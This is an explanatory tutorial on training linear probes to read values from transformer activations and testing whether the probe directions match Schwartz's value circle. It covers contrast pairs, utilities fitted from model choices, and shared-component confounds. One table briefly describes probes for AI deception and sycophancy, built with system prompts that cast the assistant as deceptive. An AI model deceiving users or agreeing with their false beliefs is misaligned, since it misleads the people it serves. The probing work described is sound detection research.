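# Reading values from transformer activations: how to build a probe and how to validate it against a target geometry

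## Values, activations and probes: the basic terms

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network holds while it processes an input. Researchers take a trained network, leave it unchanged, record the numbers it computes partway through, and train a much smaller model, the probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to two 2015 studies that looked for grammatical and semantic properties in word embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words). More recently, researchers have applied the method to values, training probes to tell whether a text expresses kindness or a wish for power, or which of two tasks a chatbot would choose. Some also test whether the probes for different values are related to one another as a psychological theory predicts.

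### Inside a transformer

Transformers are the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a starting vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. Larger models have more layers and longer vectors.

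Each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can pick up the word "river" just before it. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, give a rule that in words comes to this, if one leaves out a rescaling step:

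new = old + attention(old) + MLP(old + attention(old))

The vector at any layer is therefore the starting vector plus every update from earlier layers. This running sum is the residual stream, and most value probes take their input from it. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A 20-token sentence in a 16-layer model produces 320 activations, one after each layer at each position, so the researcher has to choose which to record or how to average them.

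### A linear probe in three numbers

The simplest common probe computes a score from an activation:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of w and x and adding the results. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples until the score is high for examples with the property and low for those without it.

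Suppose activations had only three numbers, and training a probe for benevolence (concern for the people close to oneself) gave w = (1, −2, 0.5) and b = −1. A text about doing a sick neighbour's shopping gives the activation (3, 0.5, 2), which scores 3 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 2. A bus timetable gives (0, 1, 2), which scores 0 − 2 + 1 − 1 = −2. With the cut-off at zero, the probe labels the shopping text as benevolent and the timetable as not benevolent.

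The weights w also form an arrow in the space of activations, called the probe direction. Moving an activation along this direction raises the score. Moving it at right angles, for example by (2, 1, 0), leaves the score the same, because 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. Researchers can also get a direction without training a classifier, by subtracting the mean activation on examples without the property from the mean on examples with it. This direction is called the difference in means.

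Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs to see whether the output changes. Adding w to the timetable's activation gives (1, −1, 2.5), which scores 3.25. The probe's score goes up by simple arithmetic, so it takes an experiment to find out whether the model then writes anything kinder.

### What "value" refers to

Researchers in this area use the word "value" for at least four properties, and a probe for one may reveal little about the others.

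Often the value is one that a text expresses. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, built a dataset of about 26,000 questions, each with one answer that fits a particular human value and one that is neutral towards it. The label describes the answer, and a model could accurately represent that a speech is about power, as a human reader does, without leaning towards power itself.

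In a closely related sense, a value is a moral category. Reblitz-Richardson used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. He trained one probe for each category to tell sentences with that moral content from neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic. The label still applies to the text, but it identifies the kind of right or wrong at issue, whereas a human value in the previous sense is something a person aims at.

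Probes can also target the model's own preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed the open model Gemma-3-27B two tasks at a time and recorded which one it carried out. From many such choices they computed a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks the task, and trained a linear probe to predict it. They hoped to find an evaluative representation, which encodes how favourable something is to the model in its present context rather than a descriptive property of the thing. In their example, a model may represent ice cream as good (evaluative) or as cold (descriptive).

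"Value" also has a meaning in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and the value of a situation is the reward it can expect from that point on. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for something similar in the open model Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations in which an assistant tries to guess a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. To find a direction, they used the first paragraph written after the assistant has found the rule, and subtracted the mean activation before the point where the text satisfies the rule from the mean after it. Steering Qwen towards the low end of this direction on mathematics problems made it backtrack more often, and steering towards the high end made it persist.

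Experiments give some reason to distinguish expected success from preference, since steering along the two directions affected choices differently. When Jiang and colleagues increased activations along their expected-success direction on one of the options in a user's prompt, the model did not pick that option more often. When Gilg and colleagues added their preference direction to one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's, Gemma chose the boosted task in about 1% of answers at the most negative strength and about 99% at the most positive. The models and prompts differ, so this is not a controlled comparison.

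The "value vectors" of the attention mechanism have no particular connection with ethics or preference. For each token, every attention head (one of several units that run side by side in an attention step) computes a query, a key and a value. The match between queries and keys determines how much each position contributes, and the value is the content it contributes. Every token has such a vector, including "the" and the full stop. The phrase has other uses too. Abootorabi and colleagues call the steering directions for human values "value vectors", while in *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) a value vector is a list of ten scores calculated from a model's answers to 242 rating-scale items.

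### Schwartz's circle of values

The running example is the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. He defines values as broad goals that guide a person's life across situations and differ in importance from person to person. Schwartz (2022) lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature). They form a circle in this order, so universalism is next to self-direction, and tradition and conformity share one wedge. The values are arranged this way because an action that serves one value tends to serve its neighbours too and to conflict with the values opposite. For example, seeking power conflicts with universalism, and tradition conflicts with hedonism. Schwartz also groups the values into two opposed pairs, openness to change against conservation,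 and self-enhancement (power and achievement) against self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism belongs partly to openness and partly to self-enhancement. Neighbouring values blend into each other like hues on a colour circle, a comparison cited in *Whose Values?* (2025). Later versions of the theory divide the same circle into 19 values.

### Why a set of directions can have a geometry

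A linear probe for benevolence makes sense only if a single direction can capture how the model represents benevolence. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this assumption. As Barez and colleagues state it, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. How far an activation extends along that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation can influence behaviour accordingly. The strong version of the hypothesis covers all concepts and the weak version only some. They regard it as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

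Some of the counterexamples are circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B place the days of the week, in order, around a circle in a plane. A probe for that arrangement needs at least two dimensions, because a circle does not fit on a line. The value circle does not raise quite the same difficulty, because each value can have its own direction and the circle describes how the ten directions relate. If the ten directions followed the circle exactly, they would lie in one plane, like the hour marks on a clock face.

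The similarity of two directions is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for directions that coincide, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. For example, if the invented benevolence direction is (1, −2, 0.5), universalism is (1, −1, 0) and power is (−1, 1, 0.5), then benevolence and universalism have a cosine of 0.93, an angle of about 22 degrees. Benevolence and power have a cosine of −0.80, an angle of about 143 degrees. In this example, neighbours on Schwartz's circle point in similar directions and conflicting values point apart, as his theory predicts. Ten values make 45 pairs, and the table of all their cosines is a similarity matrix, which can be compared with the table the theory predicts.

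It makes more sense to compare the angles between directions than their individual coordinates, because the residual stream's axes have no inherent meaning. One could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match, and the computation would stay the same. The rotation would change the coordinates of every direction while preserving the angles between them.

### Four claims that a probe result may support

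Researchers who report a value probe may be claiming any of four things:

- A probe can decode the property from the activations, for texts outside its training set.
- The probe reads the intended property, and not something else that tends to accompany it.
- The directions for several properties have the arrangement that a theory predicts.
- The model uses these directions when it produces its output.

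The claim that a probe can find information in a model and the claim that the model uses that information need separate evidence. Belinkov notes that early probing work largely assumed the second followed from the first.

Gilg and colleagues' probe predicted Gemma's utilities for new tasks with a correlation of 0.867, where 1 would be perfect. But the tasks covered topics such as mathematics, coding and fiction. If Gemma chooses some topics more often than others, a probe that only recognised the topic could predict many of its choices without reading any preference. So they also tested the probe on topics left out of its training, where the correlation fell only to 0.834. They then trained a second probe on a text encoder, a separate model that turns the same task descriptions into vectors, to measure how well the text alone predicts the utilities. The probe on Gemma's activations predicted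 them better. These checks make it much less likely that the probe only recognises topics.

Probes can each read the right property without their directions having the predicted arrangement. For example, ten value directions could each identify their own value perfectly while all being at right angles to one another. All 45 cosines would then be zero, and the directions would not form a circle. Moral Foundations Theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, form one group, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity, which bind people into communities, form another. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for these six foundations had clearly distinct directions, with an average cosine of roughly 0.22 to 0.27 depending on the layer, but the directions did not fall into those groups. The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which the theory places in different groups.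 This is weak evidence against the theory, though. Six categories can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, and even a perfect match would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even if the arrangement is there, the model may compute its answers some other way. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps round the circle on which it represents the months. When the researchers transplanted the relevant part of the activations from a month question into a plain addition problem, the model tended to output the sum, 14, and never a month. The information about the answer appeared by layer 18, but a probe could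 not reliably find the circle of months at that position before layers 22 to 25.

Engels and colleagues had concluded from their own interventions that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B do use the circles in such calculations. The two results may be compatible. Altering the circle at the position of "August" could change the answer by changing which month goes into the sum, even if the model computes the sum elsewhere and in another form. If so, a claim that the model uses the circle needs to specify the position and the step of the calculation.

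Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires an intervention, such as steering or removing a direction. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could recover how deeply brackets were nested, but deleting the corresponding part of the activations had almost no effect on the model's performance. Interventions can also mislead, because a model may keep a second copy of the information that the researcher removed, and steering may work through a pathway that has little to do with the concept.

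Vectors that steer a model towards different values may not be arranged as Schwartz's circle predicts. Abootorabi and colleagues tested two kinds of steering vectors on the base version of the open model Qwen3.5-9B. They built one kind from differences in activations and used other methods to tune the other kind towards a desired output. Both kinds steered about equally well. The vectors built from activation differences had rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 with Schwartz's circle, but the tuned vectors had correlations of only 0.03 to 0.12, too small to distinguish from chance.

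## Stating the target geometry before training

Anyone who looks for a pattern in the 45 similarities among ten values after measuring them will probably find one. If benevolence and security have similar directions, one can say that both involve keeping people from harm, and if their directions are opposed, that benevolence concerns other people while security concerns oneself. To rule out such after-the-fact explanations, researchers need to fix a target geometry before anyone tests the probe. The target geometry consists of the angles, distances, order or grouping that a theory or human data predict.

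### Four kinds of target

A utility scale assigns one number to each option. It predicts that a model that picks task A over B and B over C should also pick A over C, and that one direction in the activations puts new tasks in the right order. Frequent cycles, where the model picks C over A instead, would refute the scale. If the choices are consistent but no single direction orders new tasks correctly, the scale still describes the model's behaviour, but the prediction about its activations is wrong.

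Moral Foundations Theory predicts that the foundations fall into two groups. In the revised six-foundation version that Abootorabi and colleagues used, care and equality are "individualizing", while proportionality (rewarding people according to what they contribute), loyalty, authority and purity are "binding". Of the 15 possible pairs, 7 are within a group and 8 are across groups, and the theory predicts a higher average similarity for the 7. Equal averages would be evidence against the theory, but positive cosines across groups would not, because the theory does not treat the groups as opposites. The prediction depends on the version, since the older theory has a single fairness foundation in the individualizing group and the revised one has a form of fairness in each group. The test is again weak with six foundations, because there are only 15 ways to split them into groups of two and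 four, so even a perfect match has a p-value of about 0.07.

Schwartz's theory predicts that values are arranged in a circle. The similarity between one value's direction and the others should fall with each step around the circle, reach its lowest point at the opposite side, and then rise again. The theory would be wrong about a model if opposite values had more similar directions than neighbouring values, or if the order that best fits the directions mixed up the four higher-order groups.

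Psychologists often place emotions on a plane, with valence (how pleasant the emotion is) on one axis and arousal (how activated the person is) on the other. *Beyond Independent Labels* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026), a paper on detecting values in sentences, mentions circular models of emotion as relatives of Schwartz's circle. On a plane, unlike on a circle, a mild emotion can lie near the centre. If emotions lie on a plane, two directions are enough to recover how they relate. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and high in arousal, so they should lie close together. If a model represented them as far apart as fear and contentment, two dimensions would not be enough.

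### Versions of the value circle

Someone who chooses Schwartz's theory still has to choose a list of values. The table follows the circle round from openness to change.

| Higher-order group | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | self-direction in thought, self-direction in action, stimulation |
| On the border | hedonism | hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | achievement, power over people, power over resources |
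| On the border | | face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | security, tradition, conformity | personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity |
| On the border | | humility |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | benevolence (caring, dependability), universalism (concern for all, nature, tolerance) |

Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues introduced the 19-value version in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012). They looked for separate ideas within each of the ten definitions and checked them against maps of survey answers from 344 samples in 83 countries. On these maps, for example, avoiding offence separated from obeying rules. The researchers then wrote a new questionnaire and gave it to 6,059 people in ten countries.

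One important difference between their results and the proposed order was that universalism and benevolence were swapped in all 15 samples. They had put universalism next to self-direction and benevolence on the side of humility. Schwartz's list of ten values still has universalism next to self-direction, so a researcher has to say which order the target uses.

If the target uses the four groups, each border value also needs to be assigned to one of them. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022), in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, put each with the neighbouring group it correlated with more highly in most of the cultural groups. Hedonism went to openness to change, face to conservation and humility to self-transcendence.

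The 20-category version comes from research on arguments. In *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*, Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) had three crowdworkers read each of 9,324 arguments and mark which of 54 specific values lay behind it. Abootorabi and colleagues took most of their examples from the Touché data and used 20 broader categories, the 19 values plus "universalism: objectivity". The surveys described below measured 10 or 19 values, so they provide no evidence about where objectivity belongs on the circle.

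A longer list of values makes the test harder to pass by chance. Four groups have only three possible orders around a circle, ignoring rotation and mirror images, so a model with no value structure would have a one in three chance of matching. Ten values have 181,440 possible orders. But a longer list also needs more examples, and some values are rare in text. Humility appears in only 0.24% of the sentences that Yeste and Rosso used.

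### From a circle to a matrix

Abootorabi and colleagues number their 20 categories in circular order and space them equally, which puts 360/20 = 18 degrees between neighbours. For two values that are k steps apart by the shorter way round, the predicted similarity is

T = cos(18° · k)

The prediction is 0.95 for neighbours, 0.81 at two steps, 0.59 at three, 0.31 at four and 0 at five, a quarter of the way round. It then becomes negative, falling to −0.31 at six steps, −0.81 at eight and −1 at ten, on the opposite side. The 3rd and 17th values are 14 places apart in the list but only 6 steps apart by the shorter way round, so their entry is −0.31. The matrix covers 190 pairs, with 20 at each distance from one to nine steps and 10 at ten steps.

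Ten equally spaced values are 36 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine of 0.81 and values two steps apart have a cosine of 0.31. Nineteen values are about 19 degrees apart, and none has an exact opposite because 19 is odd. Yeste and Rosso work with 19 values and use distances instead of cosines. They divide the shorter arc between two values by half the circle, so the largest distance is 18/19, or about 0.95. Distances and cosines rank the pairs the same way from closest to farthest, so the choice between them matters only for a statistic that uses the sizes of the entries as well as their ranks.

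The target also affects how to prepare the probe directions. Because Abootorabi and colleagues contrast every value with neutral answers, all 20 directions may share a component for "expresses some value or other", which would raise every cosine. They subtract the average of the 20 directions from each one before computing cosines. This suits the target because each of its rows sums to zero, counting the 1 for a value's similarity to itself.

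They also built a coarser target from the same theory. It sets the distance between two values to 1 if they belong to the same sub-family, 2 if they share only a higher-order group, 5 if their groups are unrelated and 10 if their groups are opposed. This target depends on which group the researcher puts each border value in, but not on exact positions around the circle.

### Order without equal spacing

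Schwartz and Cieciuch state that the theory concerns only the order of the 19 values around the circle, and they draw the values at equal distances for convenience. *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012) describes the two possible structures in terms that go back to the psychologist Louis Guttman. A circulant has equal distances around the circle, and a quasi-circumplex has the same order but allows unequal distances. Schwartz's theory predicts a quasi-circumplex, so the equal spacing in the cosine matrix is an added assumption.

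The difference can affect a result. Suppose that four values in a row lie at 0, 5, 10 and 60 degrees. The first and third are two steps and 10 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.98. The third and fourth are one step and 50 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.64. The values are in the right order, but in the equally spaced matrix the third and fourth are the more similar pair. Comparing ranks instead of sizes does not solve this, because the pairs' similarity ranks also differ.

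Human values are unevenly spaced around the circle. In Schwartz and Cieciuch's data, the original values within each higher-order group lay slightly closer together, and the new values face and humility filled large gaps on either side of conservation. They therefore compared each cultural group with the average human map instead of an equally spaced circle. They published the map's coordinates, so a researcher can use them to compute a target matrix. Alternatively, a researcher can test only the order of the values by checking whether the similarities in each row fall and then rise as expected.

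The entry of −1 for opposite values is also stronger than the theory requires. The theory requires only that opposite values have the lowest correlation, which need not be negative. Steinmetz and colleagues estimated this correlation at −0.20 to 0.04 in the three datasets that best fit the circle. They suspect that response habits partly explain this, since people who rate everything highly make all the correlations more positive. If that shift is the same for every entry, it changes the absolute error between two matrices but not their correlation.

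### How well people fit the circle

Early support for the theory came mostly from multidimensional scaling, a method that places values on a map so that highly correlated values lie close together. Researchers then judged by eye whether the map matched the predicted circle. Steinmetz and colleagues cite evidence that the method is biased towards showing circles.

Schwartz and Boehnke (2004), in *Evaluating the structure of human values with confirmatory factor analysis*, ran the first formal statistical test. They specified the pattern of correlations beforehand and measured how far answers from 10,857 people in 27 countries departed from it. The data supported the ten values and a modified quasi-circumplex, but not a simple circumplex. Steinmetz and colleagues object that the analysis pooled many samples and so could not show whether the circle holds in each culture.

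*A Test of the Quasi-Circumplex Structure of Human Values* (Perrinjaquet, Furrer and colleagues, 2007) used similar methods and found little support for the circle among French and Swiss respondents. The main problem was that some values correlated too strongly with one another for the analysis to separate them. Two samples from neighbouring countries are too few to settle whether values form a circle, but they show that a circle that appears on a map may fail a stricter test.

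Steinmetz and colleagues then collected 318 correlation matrices covering 251,239 people and sorted them by similarity into eight clusters. Three clusters fitted the circle well, both statistically and in the order of the values. Two clearly failed, and their data looked more like two groups than a circle, with openness and self-enhancement values in one group and conservation and self-transcendence values in the other. Culture alone did not explain which clusters fitted, and the questionnaire and the respondents' ages also seemed to matter.

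The largest test of the 19 values is more favourable. Schwartz and Cieciuch analysed answers from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and the pooled map had all 19 values in the predicted order. That order had been revised from the one proposed in 2012 to put benevolence next to self-direction, as the 2012 data had suggested. Schwartz and Cieciuch then compared each group's map with the pooled map on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. All 49 groups scored above 0.90 on the dimension that separates personal from social values, and 40 did so on the dimension that separates growth from self-protection. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85 on the second. Since the pooled map came from the same 49 groups, these scores mainly measure how closely each group resembles the average of all 49.

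All these circles describe differences between people, and a pattern across a population need not exist in any one person. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, tested this with five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. Their model places people and values on the same map, with each person nearest the values they rate highest. The values formed a circle in roughly the predicted order in every sample, and the map represented most individuals well. This result may be the most relevant to probing, because a single language model is more like one respondent than a population.

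### Importance or meaning

The classic circle comes from people's ratings of how important each value is to them. Power and achievement are neighbours because people who consider one important, relative to their other values, tend to consider the other important too. Most value probes instead read which value a text expresses, and two values can be related in meaning even if different people prioritise them. For example, freedom and obedience are opposed as priorities, but texts about either often mention rules and authority. A probe might therefore give them similar directions and still classify the texts correctly.

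*Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies that asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil directly about the meaning of values. In most of the studies, the researchers turned the answers into a map, then used Procrustes analysis to rotate, flip and rescale it to match Schwartz's model as closely as possible. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

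| Task | Participants | Match with Schwartz's model |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the similarity of 16 specific values, such as wealth and equality | 109 | 0.86 |
| Rate the similarity of the ten values | 111 (UK), 69 (Brazil) | 0.89, 0.92 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the ten | 156 | 0.80 |
| Compare 57 specific values with the four groups | 107 | 0.68 |
| Place 57 values on Schwartz's two dimensions | 167 (UK), 86 (Brazil) | 0.73, 0.72 |
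| Sort 57 values into piles | 129 | 0.49 |
| Arrange 57 values on a screen, with similar ones close together | 152 | 0.71 |

Meaning and importance therefore have broadly similar structures, but the match depends heavily on the task. It was closest when participants compared the ten values and could see a short definition of each. The task with Schwartz's two dimensions is weaker evidence, because participants had read a summary of the theory first. When people sorted values freely into piles, the circle largely disappeared. Self-transcendence and conservation values went together at one end, and self-enhancement and openness values at the other. Steinmetz and colleagues found the same two groups in their worst-fitting clusters.

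The 152 people who arranged values on a screen also rated how important each value was to them. The map of meaning from their arrangements and the map of importance from their ratings matched at 0.74. So even a probe that captured meaning exactly as people do would not exactly reproduce the circle of importance.

The target should match what the probe reads. For a probe trained on texts that express values, a matrix of similarity ratings is the better target, and Coelho and colleagues have made theirs public. Correlations of importance suit a probe that reads which values a model prioritises, especially if the researcher can measure those priorities across many prompts or personas. Many researchers use the theoretical circle for either purpose. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), for instance, uses Procrustes analysis to compare ten directions from a language model with Schwartz's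 circle. This is a reasonable first test, but a moderate match is hard to interpret because it could reflect a fault in the model's representation or the difference between meaning and importance.

### What to write down in advance

The plan should begin with the list of values, their order and each border value's group. It should then give the complete matrix and the reason for choosing equal spacing, human coordinates or similarity ratings.

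A target geometry also needs rival targets, because quite different structures can resemble a circle. If a model separated the 9 personal values on the 20-category list (from self-direction to personal security) from the 11 social ones and made no other distinction, its similarity matrix would have a correlation of 0.53 with the equally spaced circle. That is slightly above 0.51, the best result that Abootorabi and colleagues report. Their directions may contain more structure than these two clusters, but the correlation alone cannot show this. The order of benevolence and universalism is even harder to determine, because swapping them in the ten-value matrix gives a new target that has a correlation of 0.91 with the old one.

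Yeste and Rosso used two other rival geometries in their work on text classifiers. One was a circle with the 19 values in random order. The other was based on how often two values occur in the same sentence, which matters because a probe may learn that two values appear together rather than that they share a motive. When they penalised the classifier during training for predicting values far from the correct ones, the true circle helped no more than the random one. When they used the circle after training to choose among the classifier's predictions, only the true order made the chosen sets of values more consistent with Schwartz's theory.

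The plan should name a layer, or a rule for choosing one. A researcher who tests all 16 layers of a small model and reports the best has 16 chances to match the target geometry by luck. If the layers were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be 56%. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is lower but still above 5%. A safer rule is to choose the layer where the probes best identify values in new texts, without looking at the angles between the probes' directions.

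Finally, the plan should name the statistic for comparing the two matrices, such as a rank correlation, and the result that would count as a failure. For the circle, failure could be a correlation no higher than the one for the split between personal and social values.

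## Building the labelled examples and choosing what to record

Once the target geometry is fixed, the researcher needs labelled examples and a rule for turning each one into a single activation. Either choice can determine the result before training starts. For instance, a poor set of comparison texts can make ten unrelated values look alike.

### Labels from people and from models

The most direct way to get labels is to ask people which values a text expresses. Abootorabi and colleagues started from the Touché arguments, which crowdworkers had already labelled. They turned each argument's conclusion into a question and its supporting premise into the answer that expresses the value. The Touché data has no neutral answers, so they used an open model, Gemma-4-26B, to write them, each with one of six strategies, such as questioning a proposal's cost or citing a counter-example.

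People wrote one answer in each pair and a model wrote the other, so a direction could partly encode whether a model wrote the answer. Abootorabi and colleagues kept the lengths similar, averaging 22 tokens for the human answers and 27 for the generated ones. After they had Gemma paraphrase both answers and repeated the analysis, the vectors built from activation differences still fitted the circle. A manual check of 100 generated answers found 89 valid. Most of the others either still expressed the value or differed too little from the human answer.

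A model can also do the labelling. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* collected 26,334 real user questions related to values and had the models under study answer them, with and without an instruction to hold a particular value. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the answers by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers compared a sample of its labels with human judgements. This removes the authorship problem because the same model wrote both the answers that expressed the value and those that did not.

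A probe can be highly accurate even when its labels are wrong. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) used about 250 sentence pairs for each of 17 concepts, and human raters checked a sample. For moral valence, raters accepted the pair as valid in only 45% of ratings, because the comparison sentences were morally bad rather than neutral. A probe easily separates good from bad sentences, but its direction runs from bad to good instead of from neutral to moral. For another concept, about 72% of the pairs had swapped labels, which Henry corrected.

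### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two examples that differ in the property of interest and as little else as possible. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a different kind of pair for each of three behaviours.

| Behaviour | What stays the same | What changes | Tokens recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | The user's request and an unfinished true statement | Whether the system prompt describes the assistant as honest or deceptive | The statement |
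| Awareness of high stakes | The broad situation | The wording and how much is at stake | All the content words |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) | The user's message | The assistant's reply | The reply |

Researchers can build value pairs in the same ways. They can put an instruction to prize tradition before a fixed text, which controls the wording tightly, but the resulting direction may encode the instruction more than the value. They can also use two different replies to one question. This is closer to how values are ordinarily expressed, but a probe could separate the replies by their vocabulary rather than by the value.

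Well-chosen comparison texts reduce the vocabulary problem. In Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy data, 29% of the non-sycophantic replies agreed with a user who was right, so a probe that only detected agreement would misclassify those replies as sycophantic. For tradition, similar comparison texts would mention festivals and grandparents without treating customs as worth keeping.

### Utilities from the model's own choices

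Labels for the model's own preferences have to come from its behaviour. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed models two outcomes at a time, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a kayak, and asked which they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often each outcome won.

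They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a standard way of turning noisy comparisons into a scale. It gives every outcome a bell curve of possible utilities with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Equal means give Φ(0) = 0.5, an even split. The fitting procedure adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible.

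Suppose that a mug has a mean of −0.5, a kayak 0.5 and a flat in New York 1.5, all with a variance of 0.5. The square root of the sum of any two variances is then 1. The kayak should beat the mug with probability Φ(1) = 0.84, and the flat should beat the kayak equally often. The formula also predicts that the flat beats the mug with probability Φ(2) = 0.98. If the model chose the mug over the flat half the time, no single scale would fit its choices well. With variances of 2 instead of 0.5, the kayak would beat the mug with probability only Φ(0.5) = 0.69.

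Mazeika and colleagues asked about only 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes. They concentrated on pairs whose estimated utilities were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, because these are the most informative. The fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a simulated respondent that answered at random.

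Asking in both orders matters because some models favour one position. Asked both ways, a model that always answered "A" would pick each outcome half the time and look indifferent. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead estimates the position bias as a separate term in a Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the Thurstonian model but uses a logistic curve. The bias was large in several language models.

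A researcher can also train a linear probe on choices, using the difference between two options' activations. This still gives each option its own score, because w·(x − y) = w·x − w·y. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) tested both approaches on people's preferences between two replies, and found that probes trained on differences ranked new pairs about as well as probes trained on single replies.

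A good fit does not establish how to interpret the utilities. Only differences between means matter, so a mean of 0.5 in one model is not comparable with 0.5 in another. Models may also assume different starting points. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may assign little utility to news of a cure for cancer if it assumes cancer has already been cured.

The fitted preferences may also fail to influence behaviour in other settings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) told models that a sponsor would fund an outcome if their work won a competition. It compared work done for high- and low-utility outcomes and found a gap between utilities and behaviour, although all 28 sets of utilities had predicted held-out choices with over 85% accuracy.

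Utilities are suitable labels when the target is a single scale, and Gilg and colleagues used them to train their preference probe. Utilities alone do not provide ten value directions, because one number per outcome does not show whether the model prefers that outcome for security, achievement or something else.

### Why a shared neutral pool makes values look alike

A direction computed as a difference in means depends on both groups of texts. A convenient design collects texts for each of ten values and compares them all with one pool of neutral texts, perhaps encyclopedia entries and timetables. If the value texts are all opinionated and in the first person, and the neutral texts are neither, every direction will contain that same difference in style.

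The effect is easy to calculate. Write the direction for value i as

d_i = v_i + s

where v_i belongs to that value alone and s is the part that all the directions share. Let v_i have squared length a² and s have squared length b². The dot product of two directions is

d_i·d_j = v_i·v_j + v_i·s + s·v_j + s·s

If the individual parts are independent of one another and of s, the first three terms average zero, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Only s·s = b² remains. Each direction has squared length a² + b², so the expected cosine is

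b² / (a² + b²)

When the shared and individual parts are equally long, ten unrelated values have an average pairwise cosine of 0.5. If the shared part is twice as long, the average is 0.8.

A shared component would also distort a real circle. If the individual parts of two values have cosine t, their full directions have cosine (a²t + b²)/(a² + b²), where a and b are the lengths of the individual and shared parts. When these lengths are equal, the cosine between opposite values rises from −1 to 0, and the cosine between neighbours on a circle of ten values rises from 0.81 to 0.90. The pairs keep the same order by cosine, so a rank correlation with the target would not change.

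The order changes if some values have weaker individual parts than others. With b² = 1, two unrelated values with a² = 0.25 have a cosine of 0.8, while two with a² = 4 have a cosine of 0.2. The first pair would look like neighbours on the circle only because the texts express them weakly.

The remedy is to give each example its own neutral text with the same topic, length and sentence structure. "She gave up her Saturday to drive a sick neighbour to hospital" could be paired with "She spent part of her Saturday driving a hired van to the depot". Subtracting one activation from the other cancels the components they share for Saturdays, driving and third-person narration. The average difference over many pairs is closer to v_i. Reblitz-Richardson compared the two designs and found that the directions for unrelated concepts, such as tense and sentiment, were far more alike when all the examples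 shared one pool of neutral texts.

To build his moral pairs, he had Claude Sonnet 4.6 generate 1,200 candidates from handwritten examples. Automatic filters removed duplicates, pairs with one sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the other, and pairs that failed checks on keywords and similarity of meaning. A language model then judged the quality of the neutral sentences. The final set had 240 pairs, 40 for each moral foundation.

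Matching each value-expressing sentence with a neutral partner removes only what the two have in common. If every benevolent sentence is emotional and its neutral partner is not, the benevolence direction will still contain emotion. If the same is true of the other nine values, all ten directions will share an emotion component.

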